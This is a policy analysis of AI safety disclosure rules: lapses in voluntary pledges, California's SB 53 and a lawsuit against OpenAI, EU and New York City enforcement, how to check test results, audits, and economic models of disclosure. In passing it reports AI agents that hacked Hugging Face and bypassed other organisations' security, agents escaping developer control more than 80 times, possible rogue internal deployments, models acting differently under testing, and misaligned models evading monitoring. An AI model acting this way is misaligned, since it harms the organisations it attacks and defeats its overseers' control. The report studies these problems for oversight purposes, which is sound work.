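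Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. It said the delay was because the release was experimental, although anyone with a Google account could use the model by the end of March. The first card gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it had kept them and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, but it also said it had given the institute access only after the launch.

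It is unclear whether this broke a promise, because the Seoul text arguably lets an American company inform only its own government. If a testing institute receives a model after its public release, it can still find faults, but the company can no longer fix them before anyone is exposed to them.

After the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that leading companies would let it test models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic and OpenAI have since kept the promise, though late, by giving the government's AI institute models before launch.

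OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. This was defensible under the pledge OpenAI had signed in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Only OpenAI was entitled to decide whether a model met that threshold.

The clearest lapse was xAI's. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that xAI missed the deadline. In July the company launched Grok 4 with no public safety report. An adviser to xAI said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results. The framework and a model card for Grok 4 both appeared in August. Nobody could fine xAI for the delay, and it faced little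 beyond criticism from researchers at rival laboratories.

### California's first year

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was supposed to deal with such cases by making them punishable.

The law has led companies to publish new documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, the company says it will assess each new model for four dangers, including hacking and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

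OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of at least three breaches of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older internal Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

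The reply seems weakest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older scheme has no assessment for that risk, so the published results cannot simply replace the missing tier. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 also requires a public summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments a company carries out under its framework, and the three system cards don't include one for loss of control.

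Whether a company has kept a promise can depend on how the promise was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking abilities, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and only a court may be able to correct its interpretation. There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far.

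The law's duty to report incidents has had a worse start. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), presumably because nobody was killed or injured.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of the stricter SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that test, but the developer would at least have had to consider the question.

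After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Stricter rules would also bind its competitors, which may have made the request easier. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise write in their Carnegie report that California needs to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

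The state sought that information through an investigation instead, and at the end of September Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI was also making its own disclosures, and on 30 September it said it had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had bypassed their security or disrupted their services.

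Bonta sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

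These are one side's allegations. Johnson (2026) wrote in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment, but included no reply. If the figure of 80 is accurate, it is the kind of monitoring result that regulators want, and the state learned of it during an investigation rather than through the incident reports that SB 53 created. The suit's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 might still be relevant.

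Outsiders cannot yet see much of the law's effect. They do not know how many of the confidential summaries on internal use the Office of Emergency Services has received, or how good they are. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual, anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but the report could be very short if the threshold stays where it is.

### Four months of EU enforcement

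In the four months since it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission does not appear to have publicly fined one or formally accused one of breaking the AI Act. This proves little, because requests for documents are normally confidential and investigations take time. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening the case.

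That older law has already led to one dispute about disclosure before an AI release. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children. The law requires a very large platform to assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. The Commission said it would examine whether X had done this for Grok and sent the Commission the report. X said it had no tolerance for such material and restricted the image tools.

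If X did skip the report, the legal duty was not enough to make it disclose a risk before launch. But the duty gave the regulator something specific to investigate afterwards, which the British parliamentarians who complained about Gemini lacked.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had an AI disclosure duty for longer, but has enforced it poorly. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

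Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may believe its recruiters have enough influence over the outcome for the law not to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

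The audits that did appear were suspiciously favourable. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the posted ratios were above that level. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to them and post nothing.

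The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

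The frontier laws avoid some of these defects. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue leave a developer less room to declare itself exempt, and an attorney general can watch a few well-known companies more easily than a city can watch thousands of employers. New York's experience is more relevant to the developers the laws do cover, which still decide how to assess a risk and what their own frameworks mean. As in New York, a state that waits for complaints will not find many problems. The accusations against OpenAI over its missing risk tiers came from a non-profit that had read the system cards.

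### Whether duties or pledges caused any of this

No study has compared the same companies with and without a duty to disclose. Wang and colleagues say voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both so recent that little evidence exists on the strengths of either.

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. These gaps are weak evidence that early commitment or membership makes companies more open, because the early signatories were mostly the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to expect scrutiny. Wang and colleagues also suspect that these companies' existing practices suited the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had published a system card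 for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made its commitments to the White House.

Comparing different legal systems has the same problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six ways of governing AI and judged accountability strong under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, but they also cover the most capable systems, which are the hardest to oversee. Rost accepts that six cases cannot separate the effect of institutional design from that of system capability.

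Comparing one company before and after the law would be more informative, and OpenAI's record allows a rough comparison. In 2025 it could release GPT-4.1 without a system card and say that the model did not qualify for one. In 2026 it had a legally enforceable framework that listed loss of control as a danger to assess. OpenAI very probably wrote the framework because of the law, since it describes the document as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

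It is less clear which law prompted the change. OpenAI's framework covers the same four dangers that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider, so the code may have influenced the text more than California's law did. Over the same period, OpenAI's models also became far better at hacking, and its agents' attacks drew intense public scrutiny. Either development might have led the company to publish more without any statute. The new framework went further than the old one on loss of control, but by September OpenAI had published no assessment of that risk for any of the three models it had released since May.

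## Can a regulator check what it is told?

A regulator can check much of what a developer reports if it gets the model, the test records and enough time. It cannot yet rule out deliberate deception. Even an accurate report can give a false impression, because a capability test measures a model under particular conditions, and a low score may come from a weak test of a strong model.

### How a true result can mislead

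A model's score depends on the wording of the prompts, the tools it can use, its computing budget and the exact version tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills. It cites earlier research in which a single improvement, such as better prompting or training in the use of tools, raised a model's score enough to rival that of a much larger model.

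The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the maker of Larch 2 tests whether the model can break into a simulated company network. The maker's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least half of the test runs. Each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success.

If a run consists of 10 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the model gets in at least once in about 18% of runs, well below the threshold. With 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 13%, and the model gets in at least once in about 87% of runs. The result crosses the threshold at 35 attempts. The developer therefore has to add safeguards after the 100-attempt test but not after the 10-attempt test, although the model is the same.

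A team that made only one run of 10 attempts would probably see no break-in. It could truthfully report that it "did not observe" the capability, and a reader might conclude that the model cannot do it. But even a model that succeeded on 26% of its attempts would fail all 10 in about one run out of 20. By the same reasoning, 100 straight failures would put the plausible success rate below about 3%.

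The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the danger. A hacker can run software that makes attempts all night and will know when one succeeds. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen cannot easily try 100 versions and may not recognise the correct one. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a crucial fact may fail the same way every time. A regulator therefore needs to know how many attempts the developer allowed and why it chose that number.

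Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always reveal its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, a version with safeguards scored higher than one without, perhaps because the retraining that removed them had damaged the model. They recommend testing both versions.

### What a checkable report contains

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, which its authors refined with comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It covers public reports on one kind of test, but much of it applies more widely. A regulator that wants to check a result needs five things:

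- **Test design.** The developer explains which danger the test relates to, how many questions it has, who wrote and graded the answers, and what score would be worrying. It should settle on that score before seeing the results.
- **Model version.** The developer identifies the exact version, the safeguards that were active and any differences from the product it will release.
- **Raw results.** STREAM asks for summary scores, the number of runs and a margin of error. A regulator can also ask, in confidence, for the record of every attempt.
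- **Effort to draw out the capability.** This includes the prompts, tools, computing limits and attempts per question, and how long staff spent trying to raise the score.
- **What nobody tested.** The developer lists the questions it dropped, the conditions it did not try and the ways in which the test differs from the real danger.

The protocol test in the Larch 2 file falls short of this. The model had five attempts at each protocol, but the file leaves out whether one correct attempt in five was enough and whether the biologists also had five. If they had only one, the comparison exaggerates the model's lead. That lead, 41 to 33, is also small and could be luck. But the testers may have spent only an afternoon on their prompts, and a determined expert might then get a much higher score from the model.

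Two scores may not be comparable even if they come from tests with the same name. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published set of laboratory questions, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers to make the test harder. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the change, a reader comparing o3 with a model that took the original test could have seriously underestimated o3.

Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer can leave out details that are too dangerous to publish if it gives them to an independent body, such as a testing institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for an honest account of a poor test, but such an account is still useful because it lets the reader see that the test was poor.

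A regulator can check more if it hears the testing plan in advance. Belfield suggests that companies say, before training begins, which internal and outside teams will test the model, and what resources and how many weeks each will have. If a company promised eight weeks and the testers got nine days, the regulator would know to treat a reassuring result with caution.

### Reporting on models used inside the company

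Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to, so they depend even more on the developer's account of it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose four categories of questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive work in-house, such as researching AI, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure.

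| Category | What the developer would report | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking; their share of the company's computing power | Early warning of a jump in ability | Rivals learn about unreleased models and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an error might spread | Rivals learn working methods; weak oversight attracts criticism |
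| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade monitoring |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company has prepared for trouble | Fear of embarrassment may discourage the company from examining itself closely |

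For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend a short public summary and a fuller confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. This should protect trade secrets and security details, but it is less effective against embarrassment because, as they concede, a regulator can still be alarmed by what it reads in confidence.

One proposal would start with four disclosures that it describes as offering large benefits for little burden: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That proportion is probably the easiest to check, since an auditor could compare it with a sample of the company's review records. A company could much more easily exaggerate its safeguards.

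Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. California's officials could also use the proposed questions to request specific information in the internal-use summaries that companies already have to submit to them.

Charnock and colleagues admit that such reports are hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because companies' published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. This seems optimistic, since the record is useful only if someone outside the company discovers what happened. Access to a company's systems helps outsiders do that. David Rein, of the non-profit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

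### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can reveal | Main gap | Consent or legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning tests | Whether a result holds under other conditions | Covers only the model the company provides | Consent is enough for a willing company |
| Independent audit | Whether records and practices match the company's claims | Depends on the auditor's access, scope and independence | Consent is enough for a willing company; only law can bind them all |
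| Inspection | Information the company left out | Inspectors must know where to look | Law, because a company can end a visit it agreed to |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment and ignored warnings | Nobody can count on one coming forward | A company can open a reporting channel; reliable protection needs law |
| Penalties for false statements | Nothing directly, but they discourage lying | Work only if someone discovers the lie | Law |

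Rerunning tests is the most direct way to check a capability assessment, and the testing institutes already do it by consent. The conditions are often poor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Developers may also limit how many questions the evaluators can put to a model, or update it halfway through. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, a problem that researchers do not yet know how to solve, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

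Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, want auditors to examine a company's models, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Auditors still lack, among other things, a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, which would help to show whether it had trained a large model without disclosing it.

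METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much outsiders can check when companies consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to veto the report.

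The companies had other protections. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its findings, and its openness about these compromises makes the findings more credible, but a regulator could not treat the exercise as a full check.

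Legal force matters most when a company refuses to give an auditor access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when they cannot get the evidence they need. This would give companies some reason to cooperate with a voluntary audit, provided the auditor could publish the conclusion.

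Inspection powers go further, because the authority decides what to look at. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation regulators, who can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Commission's right to demand a model and its source code. Inspectors also need to question staff, because a company can hand over more documents than they can use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

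Employees know things that no document records, such as whether a manager cut a test short after a bad result. A company can promise not to punish them for speaking up, but it also decides whether it has kept that promise. Laws like those in California and Illinois give employees a legal claim that doesn't depend on the employer's goodwill. In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, combines transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections in one subtitle.

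Penalties for false statements make every other disclosure more reliable, but a ban on false statements alone would not cover misleading omissions. If Larch 2's maker reported that the model broke in during 18% of runs but left out that each run had only 10 attempts, the statement would be true. The EU's rules on answers to the Commission also penalise incomplete and misleading information, so they might cover this omission.

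### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Illinois's audit law bans payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues say that such a ban is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is critical. The companies hiring auditors by 31 December under the White House accord don't face even such a ban.

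A common safeguard in other fields is to cap the share of an audit firm's annual fees that comes from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Such a cap is difficult to apply in frontier AI because there are only a few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence about how well any of these would work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research rather than a particular funding arrangement.

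Evaluators can also lose their independence as they grow familiar with a company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would come to think like the staff around them. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove sensitive or proprietary information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and someone other than Anthropic would need to judge whether each removal followed that rule.

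A company can also narrow the scope of an audit. Desai therefore argues that reports should state clearly what the auditor did not examine, so that customers don't mistake limited findings for approval of the whole system.

### Too few people and too little computing power

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessments. The UK institute is among the largest, with £66 million a year, and CAISI has far less funding. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few public bodies could meet that standard for even one large developer.

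A shortage of computing power can affect a test's result. Testing Larch 2 with 100 attempts at the simulated network takes about ten times as much computing power as testing it with 10. An authority with only enough for 10 attempts would probably get the same reassuring result as the developer and confirm it in good faith.

Evaluators sometimes get their computing power from the companies they assess. METR discloses that several developers have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure a model's use. This saves METR, a non-profit, a great deal of money, but it also lets a developer influence how many test runs the evaluator makes. A public authority could avoid this dependence by paying for its own computing power or using a legal right to demand as much as the test requires.

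## What does economic theory predict about voluntary disclosure?

Checking developers' claims takes more staff, access and computing power than most authorities have, so it would help if developers had their own reasons to report bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller can have reasons to disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Later economists explained why this result often fails to hold and why a legal duty to disclose can backfire. None of this work is about AI, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

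### Why silence can give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. A seller with seven apples would earn more by labelling the box "at least seven" than "at least six", so buyers conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

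Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator assumes that any facts the firm withholds are very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose ten developers have one model each, with risks of 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own model's risk, but the authority knows only that there is one model at each level. The authority requires precautions costing €1 million for each point of risk it believes a model carries. If a developer stays silent, the authority assumes its model carries the average risk of all the undisclosed models. Disclosure is still voluntary, because the authority does not fine developers for silence.

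At first no developer has disclosed, and the authority assumes a risk of 5.5 for everyone. Developers 1 to 5 can reduce their burden by disclosing, so they do. The average risk of the remaining five is 8, so developers 6 and 7 now have a reason to disclose too. In this example, a developer that would gain nothing by disclosing stays silent.

| Round | Burden on a silent developer | Who now discloses | Who is still silent |
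|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5.5 million | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | €8 million | 6 and 7 | 8 to 10 |
| 3 | €9 million | 8 | 9 and 10 |
| 4 | €9.5 million | 9 | 10 |

If Developer 10 stays silent, the authority now knows it is a 10. An authority that thinks the whole process through can treat silence as a 10 from the start, as Grossman's buyers do. The result doesn't depend on competition or on buyers' previous experience with the seller, because even a monopolist with a new product does best by disclosing everything.

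Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, there is no case for a law requiring it. A broad duty could even do harm, because a company that fears lawsuits over omissions will disclose so much that buyers struggle to find the important facts. But Grossman advised "extreme caution" about extending this conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly, and accepted that a duty seems useful when buyers don't know what to ask. A house, for example, can have so many possible defects that it is cheaper for the seller to list the known ones than for the buyer to ask about each.

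Regulators of frontier models often don't know what a developer could have disclosed. If a regulator has never considered whether a coding model might delete files without permission, it will not notice that the maker of Larch 2 has said nothing about it, and so will not treat the silence as bad news.

Unravelling also requires claims that someone can verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's statement that its model is safe is hard to verify, like the doctor's claim. A statement that the model found 41 of 60 errors is easier to check, at least if the authority can rerun the test.

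### When disclosure is costly

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling. If disclosure would reveal something useful to competitors, for example, a company will disclose only news good enough to justify that cost. Investors therefore cannot tell whether a silent company's news is terrible or merely unimpressive.

Suppose disclosure costs each of the ten developers €2 million, and a silent developer initially bears a burden of €5.5 million. Developers 1 to 3 disclose, since even developer 3 pays only €5 million in total, but developer 4 would pay €6 million and stays silent. The average risk of the silent group then rises to 7, which raises the burden of staying silent to €7 million, so developer 4 discloses too. The average rises to 7.5, and developer 5 also discloses, which leaves five silent developers with an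 average risk of 8. Developer 6 would pay €8 million either way, so the process stops with developers 6 to 10 silent.

In general, when developers *k* to 10 are silent, their average risk is (*k* + 10)/2. If disclosure costs €*c* million, developer *k* gains from it only if *k* + *c* is less than (*k* + 10)/2, so *k* must be less than 10 − 2*c*. Each extra €1 million of cost therefore stops two more developers from disclosing, and at €4.5 million nobody discloses.

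The authority now treats the five riskiest models alike. Developer 10 bears €2 million less than its risk warrants, while developer 6 bears €2 million more. A confidential channel might reduce the cost of disclosure, because competitors would not see the file. If the cost fell from €2 million to €1 million, developers 6 and 7 would disclose. The authority most needs to know about developers 8 to 10, but they would still not disclose.

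### When the developer may not know

A regulator can treat a developer's silence as bad news only if it knows that the developer has information to disclose. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when investors are unsure whether a manager has any information. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller discloses a result that shows high quality but not one that shows low quality, and a buyer who hears nothing cannot rule out an inconclusive test.

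Suppose that disclosure is free again, but ten more developers join the original ten. The new developers' models have the same spread of risks, from 1 to 10, but haven't been tested. Developers 1 to 5 of the tested group disclose as before. The silent group now contains five tested models with an average risk of 8 and ten untested ones with an average of 5.5, so its average is about 6.3. Developer 6 discloses, which raises the average slightly, to about 6.4. Developer 7 would lose by disclosing, so the process stops.

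The tested developer with a risk of 10 now bears a burden of only €6.4 million, because the authority cannot tell it apart from companies that know nothing about their own models. Those companies also bear €6.4 million each, but would bear €5.5 million if the authority could identify them.

A company that has done no testing would therefore like to prove it, but ignorance is difficult to prove. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), private auditors cannot find out whether a firm has information about its risks, but the state sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the same is true of AI, a testing institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation is in the same position as a private auditor. If a developer said that nobody had tested a model on tasks longer than eight hours, the institute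 would have to take the developer's word for it.

Disclosing only part of the evidence causes a similar problem. Milgrom's result holds only if the decision-maker can detect that something is missing. In a second version of the game, the seller has many pieces of evidence but the buyer can take in only a few, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer allows for this. If a developer ran 50 tests and presented the best five, an authority that knew the total could conclude that the other 45 results were no better than the worst of the five, but not whether they were slightly worse or alarming. An authority that didn't know how many tests the developer had run could not conclude even that.

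### When silence costs too little

Real people may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another, who then had to act. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the others' actions accurately on average, and those who expected more lenient treatment withheld more.

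A small amount of leniency can have a large effect. Suppose the authority in the original ten-developer example always judges the silent group to be one point less risky than it is. Developers 1 to 7 still disclose. The other three have an average risk of 9, but the authority treats it as 8, so developer 8 gains nothing by disclosing and disclosure stops there. A disclosure cost of €1 million would keep the same three developers silent, but each would then bear a burden of €9 million, rather than the €8 million it bears under the lenient authority.

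Professional regulators may be more suspicious than laboratory players. But the finding about feedback is worrying for AI, because a regulator learns what a silent developer knew only if a document leaks, an employee speaks up or something goes wrong, which may happen years later or never. Regulators therefore get little of the practice that might have made the players more sceptical.

The incentive disappears if the authority cannot place any burden on a silent developer. Even developer 1 then saves €1 million by saying nothing, because disclosure would lead to precautions. Most testing institutes have no power to impose precautions, so unravelling gives developers no reason to tell them bad news. Developers that do so anyway must have other motives, such as free expert testing, good relations with the government or fear of what another agency might do.

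In Grossman's model, buyers penalize silence by paying less for a product the seller won't describe. AI customers might do the same for faults that affect them. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a model if its developer would not disclose how often it miscalculates doses. Customers have much less reason to pay less for a model because it might help a stranger make a pathogen. They also cannot react when a developer withholds information from a government if the exchange is confidential. For the most serious dangers, pressure to disclose would have to come mainly from an authority with power over the developer.

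### How a duty can discourage testing

Each of these failures is an argument for requiring disclosure by law. But in the models so far, companies already have the information. If a company has to look for it first, a duty to disclose whatever it finds may discourage it from looking. Joseph Farrell made this point in 1986, and Steven Shavell made it in a 1994 article. Polinsky and Shavell later showed that society can be better off without the duty.

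In one economic model, firms don't initially know how dangerous their products are and can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets good news discloses it and sells more, while a firm that gets bad news says nothing. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to disclose either result, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay to find out.

In the earlier example of 20 developers, suppose a test costs €1 million for each of the ten that have tested their models and €3 million for each of the other ten. Before testing, a developer thinks every risk from 1 to 10 is equally likely. If disclosure is voluntary, an untested developer bears a burden of about €6.4 million. A developer that tests discloses any result from 1 to 6 and hides anything worse, so its average burden is about €4.6 million. The test saves about €1.7 million on average, which is more than the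 first ten developers paid for it but less than the others would have to pay, so only the first ten bought it.

Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every result, and the authority can catch those that don't. A developer that tests will bear €5.5 million on average. One that doesn't will also bear €5.5 million, because its silence now shows only that it doesn't know its model's risk. Testing saves nothing, so no developer tests, and the authority goes from knowing the risks of six models to knowing none.

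The example exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price, so testing keeps some value under a duty to disclose, though always less than without one. They could not find a simple rule for when the duty does more good than harm. Under a duty, buyers learn about dangerous products that firms would have kept quiet about, and they are not too suspicious of firms that really don't know their product's risk. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, so more products are found to be safe and people buy some they might otherwise have avoided.

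This argument is stronger for ordinary consumer goods than for frontier AI. The extra information from voluntary disclosure is favorable, and in the example all six disclosed risks are 6 or lower. An authority worried about catastrophe mainly needs to know about models 7 to 10, whose developers disclose nothing. But the theory assumes that firms cannot make a product safer after learning its risk, so it leaves out one advantage of private testing. An AI developer that discovers a danger and tells nobody can still fix it, whereas the danger would have remained if a duty to disclose had stopped the developer from testing.

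How much testing a duty to disclose results would prevent depends on why developers test. They have good commercial reasons to look for faults that would annoy customers, and would probably keep doing so under any disclosure rules. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has less commercial value, and a bad result could delay a launch. The duty would probably discourage tests of this kind the most, even though authorities want them more than any others.

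### Requiring the tests as well as the results

The law can require companies to run tests, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government with perfect control over how much firms investigate should also make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to have such control. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous its smoke is.

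For AI, this suggests that compulsory tests solve part of the problem. If a law requires Larch 2's maker to test the model's virology skills and report the score, the company can no longer protect itself by not testing. But it still has a reason not to do more than the law requires, such as allowing the model 100 attempts instead of the required 10, or investigating a danger the rules don't mention. The EU's AI Act tries to avoid fixed tests by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods. This requirement adapts better to new dangers than a rule about 150-pound riders, but it also makes it easier for companies to dispute what they have to do.

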